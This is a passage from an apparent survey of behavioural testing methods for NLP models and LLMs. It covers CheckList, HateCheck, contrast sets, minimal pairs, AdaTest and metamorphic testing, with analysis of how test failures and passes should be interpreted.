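| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

Most of the benefit came from the list, which raised the number of bugs found by 3.3. The templates added another 0.7. If the figures after ± are standard deviations, the standard error of each difference is about 0.8 bugs. The effect of the list is then about four times its standard error, while the effect of the templates could easily be due to chance. The list's larger effect fits the fact that the unaided group mostly tested robustness, vocabulary and taxonomy, and left whole areas such as negation and coreference unexamined.

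Templates mainly produced more cases, about 40 times as many per test. Ribeiro and colleagues say that people without them sometimes tested the right idea but missed a bug because their few examples were too alike. The template group also had to learn a new tool in the same two hours, so the study may understate how much templates help a practised user. The results do not show that these ten capabilities are the right ones, since nobody tried a different list, and reminders about other features of language might have worked as well.

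### From failing a test to lacking a capability

Finding a bug is useful even if nobody knows its cause. To conclude that a model lacks a capability, a tester has to assume more:

1. The model failed most of the cases.
2. The expected answers are correct.
3. The model had a way to give those answers.
4. It failed because of the capability in question, and not because of something else in the sentences.
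5. The sentences are a fair sample of how the capability comes up in the task.

If all five hold, it is reasonable to say the model lacks the capability, at least for that task. Each of the last four can be false in practice.

Even a simple test can have wrong labels. One of CheckList's semantic role tests pairs questions like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?", which are not duplicates. Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed that the released suite labelled such pairs as duplicates, apparently by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues had reported that RoBERTa failed 100% of these cases. RoBERTa also failed 100% of pairs like "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", which are duplicates. If Ribeiro and colleagues used the same wrong labels for the first test, RoBERTa got every case in that test right, and it would have been answering "not duplicates" in both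 tests whenever the two names swapped places.

BERT failed 98.4% of neutral sentences containing negation, such as "This aircraft is not private", but this result is almost no evidence about whether BERT understands "not". BERT also failed 94.6% of neutral sentences without negation, so the failure rate was less than four percentage points higher on the negated ones. BERT had no neutral label, so its output counted as neutral only when the probability it gave to "positive" was in a middle range, which was rare. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that a similarly trained BERT gave its top label an average probability of 0.97 on the sentiment suite.

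The same test is more informative about Amazon's service, which could answer "neutral". It failed on 4.8% of the plain neutral sentences and 74.2% of the negated ones. The two sets of sentences are not perfectly matched, but negation is the obvious explanation for such a large increase. Any test of a capability needs this kind of comparison with similar sentences that don't require it.

A model can fail a test because of a part of the sentence that the test isn't meant to check. "John is not a doctor, Mary is" counts as a negation test, yet BERT-large answered correctly 96.8% of the time when the man was the doctor. If the model simply couldn't handle negation, its accuracy should not depend on who is male. More recently, Racharak et al. found that one model classified "The traffic is heavy" as negative but "She thinks the traffic is heavy" as neutral, which they took as a possible sign of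 gender stereotyping. But adding "She thinks" both introduces a woman and turns a statement into a report of somebody's opinion. Without a version that begins "He thinks", there is no way to tell which change mattered.

A test can also check less than its name suggests. BERT failed only 13.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor", where "not" is next to the adjective, but it failed most cases where the negation came at the end or other words separated it from the adjective. It would therefore be too broad to say that BERT can't handle negation. RoBERTa's results were similarly uneven when it judged whether questions about time were duplicates. It never confused life "before becoming an agent" with "after becoming an agent", but it failed 34.4% of cases about eating before or after 10pm.

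BERT was 91.5% accurate on benchmark sentences with a negation. About 157 of the 872 sentences in the validation set contained one, and BERT mislabelled about 13 of them. That is a good result, and it means BERT was useful on film reviews with negations. But the rest of a real review often reveals the verdict, and the generated sentences remove those clues. A developer who wants to label film reviews should therefore give more weight to the benchmark result than to the generated sentences, while the reverse is true for one who expects short complaints about airlines.

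A model that fails a test may have the ability but not use it. Otmakhova and colleagues found that a model's skill at using a linguistic feature in its own writing did not predict its robustness to that feature in other tasks. Some failures may also occur because the prompt leaves out the tester's conventions. Luz de Araujo and Roth added each test's expected behaviour to the prompt, for example that nationality should not affect sentiment. The tests that improved most were largely about conventions, such as what counts as neutral or whether an irrelevant opening changes a question. Tests of negation, opposites and coreference were among those that worsened most, which is some evidence that the language failures were not due only to unstated expectations.

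### From passing a test to having a capability

Passing a test is even weaker evidence of a capability. For example, the commercial services passed the fairness test by labelling every sentence neutral. BERT failed it badly, always predicting "negative" when the group was black, atheist, gay or lesbian, and "positive" for groups such as Asian or straight.

The services may have seemed fairer than BERT only because they had a neutral label. BERT had to label a sentence that expresses no opinion as either positive or negative, so even a small association with the word "gay" could decide the label. A service could have the same association and still return "neutral" every time. BERT's lack of a neutral label therefore made the fairness test more sensitive, although it had spoiled the negation test. To find a small bias in the services, a tester would need sentences close to the border between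 two labels, where a small association could change the result.

Passing would be stronger evidence of a capability if the tests included such sentences, real text as well as templates, and cases with opposite right answers. Even then, the tests would cover only the kinds of failure that someone had thought to check.

### HateCheck: a capability list for one domain

CheckList's ten capabilities are meant for any language task. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) has a list for just one task, deciding whether a post is hate speech, which it defines as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one.

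Röttger and colleagues began by reading earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American charities and campaign groups that deal with online hate. Most had no technical background, but they knew what moderation systems got wrong. Several complained that systems removed posts that quoted hateful remarks to condemn them. The reading and interviews produced 59 candidate "functionalities", which are narrower than CheckList's capabilities. The researchers kept 29, grouped into 11 classes. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

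Eighteen of the functionalities that Röttger and colleagues test cover forms of hate. The other 11 cover harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word. Five trained annotators checked each test case, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of them. After the researchers removed doubtful cases and others from the same templates, 3,728 remained.

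The harmless posts turned out to be essential. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, and two commercial systems, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are their accuracies in percent on the two tests of negation:

| Test | Right label | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
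| "[Group] lives do not matter." | Hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| "No [group] deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |

Perspective labelled nearly all of these sentences hateful, and SiftNinja almost none. Perspective would therefore seem to handle negation almost perfectly if we looked only at the first row, and SiftNinja would if we looked only at the second. Over the whole suite, SiftNinja was right on 86.6% of harmless posts and 9.0% of hateful ones. Perspective caught 89.5% of hateful posts, but it also wrongly flagged more than 80% of posts that condemned hateful remarks, so a platform that relied on it could have silenced people who were objecting to abuse.

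The results for the two BERT models also show why a failure does not prove that a type of model cannot do something. The models had the same architecture, but on otherwise identical sentences about disabled people, one was right 71.0% of the time and the other 37.1%. They differed mainly in their training data, so better data might have fixed the problem.

A checklist written for one language needs changes to work in another. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out the tests for harmless words that look like slurs and for slurs that groups have reclaimed, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. The spelling tests had to change for Arabic and Mandarin.

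### Training on the tests

Once testing has revealed weaknesses, researchers can train the model on similar cases, but the model may learn the test sentences without learning the capability. To check for this, they can train it on some of the tests and evaluate it on the rest.

In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained BERT on part of HateCheck. Accuracy improved on functionalities they had left out, as long as the training data included others from the same class. When they left out a whole class, such as everything on negation, accuracy on that class did not change significantly. Performance on ordinary tweets fell.

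After the extra training, the model misclassified a harmless tweet, a plea for a scholarship written with spaces between the letters. The probability it gave the correct label, "not hateful", fell from 98.46% to 1.39%. HateCheck contains hateful posts with spaced-out letters, to test whether a model can still recognise them as hateful, but no harmless posts written this way. The model had probably learned to treat odd spacing as a sign of hate.

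Luz de Araujo and Roth compared several ways of training BERT in their study of CheckList's three suites. Training on ordinary data first, then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases, was the most reliable. The table gives the combined scores for that method without added techniques to prevent overfitting. "Seen tests" are tests that had some cases in the training data, but the scores come from new cases.

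| | Before | Seen tests | Unseen tests | Unseen capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

All three models gained about 20 points on the tests they had seen. For sentiment, much of that gain carried over to unseen tests and some to unseen capabilities, but for reading comprehension almost none did. Results on the seen tests alone would not have revealed this difference.

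Closely related tests could interfere with each other. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns tended to apply the same answer to the other, and could do worse on it than a model trained on neither.

Results were worse when the last stage of training left out ordinary data. One reading model scored almost perfectly on the minimum functionality tests, but its exact-match score on the ordinary benchmark fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. In another experiment, the last stage of training for a sentiment model used only invariance and directional tests, which mostly reward consistency. The model then labelled 95% of film reviews negative and more than 99% of the sentences in the minimum functionality tests not negative. It had learned to tell the datasets apart and almost always gave the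 same answer within each. Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods then available.

Writing the expected behaviour into the prompt avoids retraining, and the benefit depends less on covering each test than it does with retraining. On duplicate questions, Luz de Araujo and Roth raised GPT-3.5's combined score from 77.3 to 80.1 by adding all the instructions to a prompt that already had worked examples. When they left out the instruction for the test they were running, the score was still 78.0. On sentiment, though, adding all the instructions lowered the score from 91.3 to 89.4.

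## Templates and minimal perturbations

Testers make cases either by writing new sentences or by editing existing text. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, new sentences can isolate one phenomenon but take creativity and effort, while an edit that a program can apply is harder to devise but yields many cases at once. CheckList's software supports both methods and can generate thousands of cases in seconds, so most of the remaining work is making sure the expected answers are right.

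### From one template to 120 cases

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate templates with "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The words in braces are slots, and the tester writes a list for each one. For example:

- NEGATION: didn't, don't, can't say I, wouldn't say I
- POS_VERB: like, love, enjoy, admire, recommend
- THING: food, flight, service, seat, crew, film

The program forms every combination of entries from the lists (their Cartesian product). Four negations, five verbs and six things give 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 sentences, from "I didn't like the food" to "I wouldn't say I recommend the film". The tester labels them all "negative".

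Adding a seventh noun would create 20 more cases but reveal little about negation. Adding a fifth form of negation would create 30 more and might expose a new failure, because models often handle some forms but not others.

A single label works for a whole template only if it is correct for every sentence the template generates. For example, "I didn't recommend the flight" may merely report that the speaker made no recommendation. That pairing of negation and verb occurs with all six nouns, so 5% of the cases are doubtful. A model that labelled them neutral would fail 5% of the test without making a mistake. The tester can find such problems by reading one sentence for each of the 20 pairings of negation and verb.

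### Suggestions for the slots

Testers soon run out of words to fill a template, so CheckList can suggest more with a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. For "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa's suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse the lists in other templates.

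The sorting matters because the model ranks words by how well they fit the gap, and words with opposite meanings often fit the same gap. Some gaps need no sorting, such as the one in "This is a good {mask}", where any noun that RoBERTa suggests will probably work.

For synonyms, CheckList also uses WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, including senses that don't fit the sentence, so the tester can keep only the synonyms that are also likely in that position according to RoBERTa. The software also includes lists of common names, cities, countries, nationalities and religions.

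### Ready-made edits

A perturbation function takes a text and returns an altered copy. CheckList includes functions that swap neighbouring letters to imitate typos, switch between contractions and their full forms ("isn't" and "is not"), and replace the names of people and places.

When a test replaces a name in a pair of questions, the expected answer depends on whether the name changes in one question or both. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions should not affect whether they are duplicates, but BERT failed 11.8% of such cases and RoBERTa failed 9.4%.

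Masked language models can also suggest edits. One invariance test used RoBERTa's suggestions to replace neutral words in airline tweets, for example changing "the nightmare continues" to "our nightmare continues". The three commercial sentiment services failed between 9.4% and 16.2% of these cases, and BERT and RoBERTa each failed 10.2%.

Another test kept only the first word and the names in a question and had RoBERTa fill in the rest. This turned a question about getting a US visa if Donald Trump won an election into "Will the US accept Donald Trump?" BERT labelled the original and new questions as duplicates in 30.0% of cases and RoBERTa did so in 32.8%, which suggests that both relied heavily on shared names.

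### What "minimal" means

Researchers often say that an edit should be minimal, but they use the word in three senses:

- **Fewest words.** The edit changes as little text as possible. A program can measure this by counting insertions, deletions and substitutions.
- **One meaning.** The edit changes one element of what the text says, however many words that takes.
- **One causal factor.** The edit changes a feature that determines the right answer and leaves alone everything else that might influence the model.

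*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) expresses the causal sense mathematically. It divides a text's features into robust ones, which affect the correct label, and spurious ones, which only correlate with it. An edit changes the robust features by z_r and the spurious ones by z_s, and in the ideal edit z_s = 0. In a film review, "dull" would be a robust feature, and a mention of the running time might be a spurious one.

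The three senses often come apart:

| Edit | Words changed | Change in meaning | Other changes a model might use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was good." → "The film was not good." | One added | The verdict | The word "not", which a model may associate with bad reviews |
| "He forgot his coat, so I lent him mine." → "She forgot her coat, so I lent her mine." | Three | The person's sex | None that is obvious |
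| "Emily is a nurse." → "Mohammed is a nurse." | One | Who the nurse is | Sex, and what the name suggests about religion and ethnicity |

A model that treats "not" as a negative word would pass the film test without identifying what "not" applies to. Adding "The film was bad" and "The film was not bad" would expose this flaw. In the coat sentence, changing only the first pronoun would give "She forgot his coat", which takes fewer edits but introduces a second person. A tester cannot tell from the nurse sentences whether a model reacted to sex, religion or ethnicity, and would need many names that vary these separately.

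The causal sense of "minimal" matters most for a behavioural test, because the tester wants to know why the output changed. Changing few words helps the tester identify the cause, but does not guarantee that they can.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed filling gaps in ordinary test sets with edits that usually change the right answer, unlike the edits in an invariance test. In SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does. A model can exploit such a gap and still score well on held-out examples.

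To build a contrast set, an expert takes a test example x and writes a few close variations, each with its own right answer. Formally, the set is a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where y′ is the right answer for x′, d measures the distance between two texts and ε sets how close they must be. In practice, Gardner and colleagues left the judgement of closeness to experts instead of choosing a formula for d.

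Some of their edits change many words. To reverse the verdict of one film review, the editor changed the premise from "promising" to "perfect" and the gags from "copious" to "hilarious", and rewrote the ending. Changing only one word would have made the review contradict itself.

Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original. It is stricter than accuracy, since a model gets no credit for a set if it gives the same answer to an original and its opposite. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test set to 84.2% on the edited examples, with a consistency of 77.8%. On a task about whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, another model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, with a consistency of 30.1%.

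The edited examples were not much harder for people. The researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples that a colleague had edited, and their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

The results for a grammatical parser show what consistency adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase modifies "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser was right on 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edited versions, but it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs. It therefore got exactly one version right in about 76% of pairs (64.7 + 46.0 − 2 × 17.3). We would expect this pattern from a parser that usually attaches the phrase to the same word regardless of its content, and Gardner and colleagues interpret it the same way.

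Most edits took between one and three minutes, so 1,000 examples took roughly 17 to 50 hours. The parsing examples took 15 minutes each.

### Grammatical minimal pairs

Linguists have long compared sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. They counted how often a language model gave the acceptable sentence a higher probability, a test that needs no prompt or extra training.

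Probability also depends on length and on how common the words are, so the two sentences in each pair have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary item. Length is counted in entries from the researchers' word list, where "visit" and "drop by" each count as one. To check the pairs, 20 people judged five from each set. Their majority choice matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time, and individuals matched it 88.6% of the time. GPT-2, the best model in the study, scored 81.5%.

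*BLiMP*'s templates sometimes produced odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does little harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the comparison cancels it out. This does not apply to a minimum functionality test, which evaluates each sentence alone. However, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises *BLiMP* for implausible meanings and also for a lack of variety in sentence structure, which pairing does not solve.

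### Edited training data

Researchers also train models on examples edited to change the right answer. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied this to SNLI, whose examples consist of a premise and a hypothesis that may or may not follow from it. A model given only the hypotheses got 69% right, even though the task is meant to require both sentences. Editing the premises makes the same hypothesis appear with different labels. When the hypothesis-only model was retrained on the original and edited examples together, its accuracy fell to 44%.

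For models given both sentences, training on edited examples raised accuracy on edited test examples but lowered it on original ones. A model trained on 8,300 original examples scored 77.8% on original test examples and 55.4% on edited ones. A model trained on the same number of examples, including edited ones, scored 73.5% and 67.1%.

Models can also learn too little from small edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* considers texts that have several robust features, only a few of which editors change, perhaps because they rely on simple patterns. If editors always reverse a review by adding "not", for example, a model trained on the data learns little about the other ways to express a verdict. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated looser rewrites with larger changes. In some settings, sentiment classifiers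 improved more when trained on these rewrites than when trained on hand-edited examples. So an edit that makes a good test because it isolates one cause may be less useful for training.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example changes a model's answer without changing the right answer. Gardner and colleagues call this "almost the methodological opposite" of a contrast set. Attackers also search for edits that defeat a particular model, whereas Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting any model while editing, because doing so would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

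| | Right answer after the edit | Editor consults the tested model? | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance test | Same | No | Testing |
| Contrast set | Usually different | No | Testing |
| Grammatical minimal pair | One sentence acceptable, one not | No | Testing |
| Counterfactually edited data | Different | No | Training |
| Adversarial example | Same | Yes | Finding failures |

### When an edit spoils the test

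All these methods depend on the tester correctly judging how an edit affects the answer. Synonym swaps often go wrong because a word can have several senses. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about leaving an iPhone plugged in after it is "100% charged", which one program changed to "100% indicted". Another program changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of film-making to "a terrible, naturally dramatic piece" but kept the label "positive", so the test counts a model's correct answer of "negative" as a failure.

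Replacing names can also change the meaning of a test example in unintended ways. "British action wouldn't have mattered" contradicts the claim that British action would have made a big difference, but the contradiction disappears if a program replaces "British" with "Welsh" in the first statement only. Replacing "San Jose" with "Denver" in a complaint about a flight from Denver to San Jose produces a flight from Denver to Denver.

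Whether an edit is valid depends on the task. Replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" does not change the sentiment. But if the task is to decide whether the speaker went out for the film, the edit reverses the answer.

Hand-written edits can also have the wrong expected answer. Racharak et al. illustrate negation by changing "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon", and expect the answer to reverse. But "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so the answer should stay "no". If other questions in their negation test have this flaw, some of the failures they reported for GPT-4o and Gemini were correct answers. Their example of a harmless typo, "tired" becoming "tried", is also risky because "tried" is a real word.

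### How many cases are invalid?

Huang and colleagues measured the problem for CheckList and three adversarial methods, which search for words that change a model's answer. Each program edited 400 texts from each of five datasets, making 8,000 cases in total. BERT-based models appeared to fail 3,262 of them, or 40.8%.

The researchers then took 100 apparent failures from each dataset and had three people judge each one. Of these 500 cases:

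- 44% were false alarms, in which the right answer was no longer the one the test expected
- 71% did not preserve the original meaning
- 57% did not read naturally
- 15% both preserved the meaning and read naturally

If the sample is representative, only about 1,800 of the 3,262 failures were real, and the models' failure rate was about 23% instead of 41%. The figures pool all four programs, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for CheckList alone. They also cover only cases that the models failed, and invalid cases are likely to be overrepresented among those.

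A short calculation shows why. Suppose there are two labels, the edit has reversed the right answer in a share v of cases without the tester noticing, and the model's true error rate is e. The model appears to fail when it answers an invalid case correctly or a valid case wrongly. The measured failure rate is therefore

v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e,

and the first term is the part due to false alarms. With v = 10% and e = 20%, the measured rate is 26%, and 31% of the failures are false alarms. With e = 5%, the measured rate is 14%, and 68% are false alarms. A perfect model would still "fail" 10% of cases. A test suite that was good enough for a weak model may therefore be misleading for a strong one.

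Huang and colleagues also built a filter, AEON, which scores each edited text on whether it keeps the original meaning and how natural it is. For meaning, AEON compares the words around each edit as well as the whole text. It uses both because a one-word change tends to be hidden in a whole-text comparison, and comparing only the changed word can mislead, since BERT represents "accept" and "reject" as quite similar. For naturalness, AEON hides each word in turn and checks the probability that a masked language model assigns to it.

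The filter reduced the share of failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%. That is a useful improvement, but people still need to check a sample of the remaining failures before reporting a failure rate.

### Rewording the template

Even when every case is valid, the result may depend on how the tester phrased the template. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) manually reworded templates from earlier studies of social bias. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation". A small group of experts reviewed the new versions, and the researchers kept those that a majority approved. They then tested RoBERTa models on the original and reworded templates.

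The sentiment test compared the scores of sentences that differed only in whether the person was male or female. Each template led to one of three verdicts: higher scores for men, higher scores for women, or no significant difference. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different verdict from the original. Nine of these went from favouring men to no significant difference, three went the other way, and one went from favouring men to favouring women. Small shifts across the significance threshold may explain some of these changes, but not the reversal.

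Larger changes appeared when a masked language model filled in the person in "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]". With the original wording, the model associated 21.1% of negative traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 71.0%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 2.7%. A researcher could therefore have reported a strong association in either direction. The average over the reworded templates was 55.3%, which Seshadri and colleagues describe as a 162% increase over the original.

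In toxicity detection, rewording raised one measure of bias by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. This measure adds up how far each group's rate of missed toxic comments is from the overall rate. Another measure, based on harmless comments the model wrongly flagged, fell by about 25%.

A percentage reduction in bias can obscure how large the underlying gap was and whether it changed direction. Seshadri and colleagues report an 81% reduction on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the gap between female and male words was small to begin with and went from −0.037 to +0.007. On a related measure, putting the single original template into the passive voice moved the gap from −0.114 to +0.175.

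Few people would expect changing "is" to "was" to reverse a conclusion about gender, although the rewordings did not have to be exact paraphrases and a change of tense can matter. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) found similar results with more models and a wider range of sentence structures. A tester should write several versions of each template and report the results for each version, since a single version cannot show how much the wording matters.

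### Tests that language models write

A language model can suggest whole test cases as well as words for a slot. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, introduced AdaTest, in which a person and a language model take turns:

1. The user supplies a few tests on a topic, such as statements about immigration that a sentiment model should not call negative.
2. The program puts about seven of them into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 similar ones.
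3. The program runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly it fails.
4. The user looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into topics.
5. The tests that the user kept go into the next prompt.

Each round of suggestions starts closer to a failure. One user began with "This is not good", which the sentiment model gave a probability of 0 of being positive. Among later suggestions, the model gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" a probability of 0.28 and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a probability of 0.94.

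Ribeiro and Lundberg had ten experts use both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, including many on topics where CheckList's templates had shown failure rates of only 0% and 4%. For example, Microsoft's service handled "I really liked this place" correctly but called "I really like this place" neutral.

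In another study, 24 people without a technical background looked for harmless political statements that a toxicity detector flagged as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves. They always used AdaTest second, so practice may explain part of the gain. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most.

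AdaTest depends on the user to reject bad suggestions. GPT-3 proposed "I'm tired of being silenced" as a statement that should not count as negative, which is plainly wrong. Results also depend on who the user is. People were only half as likely to confirm a statement as something they might post when a participant from the opposite political side had written it on their behalf.

AdaTest searches for failures, as adversarial attacks do, so the number it finds is neither a failure rate nor a fair way to compare models. Ribeiro and Lundberg developed tests against Microsoft's service and then ran them on Google's. Most topics revealed failures at once, but the immigration topic revealed none until GPT-3 suggested a new round of tests aimed at Google's model.

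AdaTest can also help repair a model. Training on the failures it finds often created new ones. For example, after training to stop treating neutral statements about immigration as negative, a model also labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral. Further rounds found and corrected such errors. On a separate, difficult set of question pairs, a model's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 53.8% after training on AdaTest cases but fell to 32.9% after training on CheckList cases. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) objects that AdaTest does not account for interference between concepts. According to *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024), a successor, AdaTest++, gives more weight to what people do well, such as forming and testing hypotheses.

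In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) used Meta's Llama 2 to generate 100,000 sentences for each task, starting from words in existing datasets. Llama 2 and the model under test then both classified the sentences. The researchers kept the 10,000 on which the two models' probabilities differed most, looked for recurring phrases, and wrote templates to test the patterns they suspected.

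This produced 12 patterns for sentiment and eight for toxicity. A RoBERTa model with 92.4% accuracy on an ordinary benchmark scored 10.2% on sentences like "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A smaller model, DistilBERT, misclassified every sentence like "I was blown away by this book." A RoBERTa model for detecting toxicity flagged about 91% of sentences like "This book is awful" as toxic, though they are negative but harmless.

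A disagreement between two models does not show which is wrong. Llama 2 was 93.0% accurate on the sentiment benchmark, barely better than the models under test, so people had to decide. The method also misses sentences that both models get wrong in the same way. Irony was a common cause of errors, but Zhao and colleagues could not turn it into a template, so it is missing from their results.

Researchers are still trying to automate more of the testing process. *AutoTestForge* (2025) presents an automated framework for testing language models, and *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (2026) argues for developing AI around tests from the start. Better language models should write fewer nonsensical cases, but a model that writes both the cases and the expected answers can repeat its mistakes in both. Labelling by people who have not seen the expected answers, as in most of Otmakhova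 and colleagues' tasks, guards against this, because a reviewer who sees the expected answer first may simply accept it.

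## Testing models that write free text

A program can easily check a classifier's output because it only has to compare labels. A generative model may answer a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full paragraph, and its answer may change from one run to the next. All three kinds of CheckList test still work on such models, but the tester has to decide how to interpret the answers and how many times to ask each question.

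### Reading and comparing answers

The simplest way to make free-text answers easy to score is to restrict their format. Racharak et al. told their models to answer only "yes" or "no", which made the replies as easy to compare as labels. Longer answers need parsing. For mathematics problems, a common rule is to take the number after the phrase "The final answer is", or the last number in the response if the phrase is missing. A model that wrote "Oliver has 190 kiwis, 5 of them small" would get no credit for the correct answer, 190, because the last number is 5.

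When the wording is free, the program has to compare meanings. Usually a small language model turns each answer into a vector, and the program computes their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The tester picks a threshold above which two answers count as equivalent. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, points out that the similarity score then becomes part of the oracle, so its mistakes become mistakes in the test. "Unknown" and "The passage doesn't say" mean the same thing here, but their vectors may be far apart.

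Computer code is easier to compare because a program can run it. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that gives a model two wordings of the same request for a database query, runs both of the queries it writes and compares the results.

Results also depend on the prompt. A generative model receives both a text and a prompt with instructions for using it. An invariance test normally edits the text and keeps the prompt fixed, so its result holds only for that prompt. In the negation tests of Racharak et al., for example, GPT-4o passed 84% and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 64% when the prompts included background information. Without that information, they passed 66% and 60%, a difference of three questions out of 50.

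### One test from input to verdict

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe a free program that runs such tests automatically. The user chooses a model, a set of unlabelled texts, a task prompt and one or more metamorphic relations (rules for how the answers to related inputs must relate). One of their tests of GPT-4o went like this:

1. The source input was a statement, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", and a question about which geological features glaciers form.
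2. The chosen relation was that adding random spaces should not change the answer, so the program added spaces to make the follow-up input.
3. The program put both versions into the same prompt, which asked for a short answer using only the information given, or "unknown" if that was not enough.
4. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces.
5. The program compared the answers, found that they differed and reported a violation.

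The violation does not show which answer is wrong. Cho and colleagues say that "unknown" is correct because cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. But glaciers do carve cirques, so "cirque" is a true answer to the question. It is wrong only because the prompt told GPT-4o to use only the statement. The example also doesn't establish that the spaces caused the change, since it gives only one answer to each version.

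LLMORPH makes simple edits, such as typos, with ordinary code. For harder ones, such as paraphrases, it prompts a language model with a few examples. By default this is the model under test, though the user can choose another. If the model under test paraphrases badly, using it will produce bad tests. The program discards pairs that don't meet a relation's conditions.

By default, LLMORPH treats two free-text answers as equivalent if their similarity is 0.8 or higher and as different if it is 0.4 or lower. Taken literally, these thresholds mean that a pair with a similarity of 0.6 would fail the test whether the relation required the answers to match or to differ.

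Hyun, Guo and Babar (2024) built an earlier framework, METAL, which had 13 relations, and used it to test three models on six tasks. They did not check how many of the violations were real errors.

### 36 relations on three models

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni first built LLMORPH for a much larger experiment, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and collected 191 distinct relations covering 24 tasks. Most of the relations require the answer to stay the same, and the next largest group requires it to change.

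The researchers implemented 36 of the relations for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and identifying how two people or things in a text are related. They drew 1,000 inputs from a standard dataset for each task and ran about 560,000 tests in total on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model built on Mixtral.

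The average failure rate was 18%. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 18% and Hermes 21%. Failure rates varied far more between relations than between models. When the researchers joined two premises that each supported the same conclusion, the models failed only 2% of the time. When they swapped two entities whose relationship has a direction, the models failed 80% of the time. For example, if Ann is Ben's "mother", Ben should be Ann's "son" or "child".

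The datasets included correct answers, so the researchers could also check the answer to each original text. The first column below gives the failure rates they reported. The other two columns, calculated from their rounded results, give the share of original answers that did not match the dataset's label.

| Task | Failure rate | Original answer wrong, failed pairs | Original answer wrong, passed pairs |
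|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 12% | 25% | 24% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 17% | 32% | 28% |
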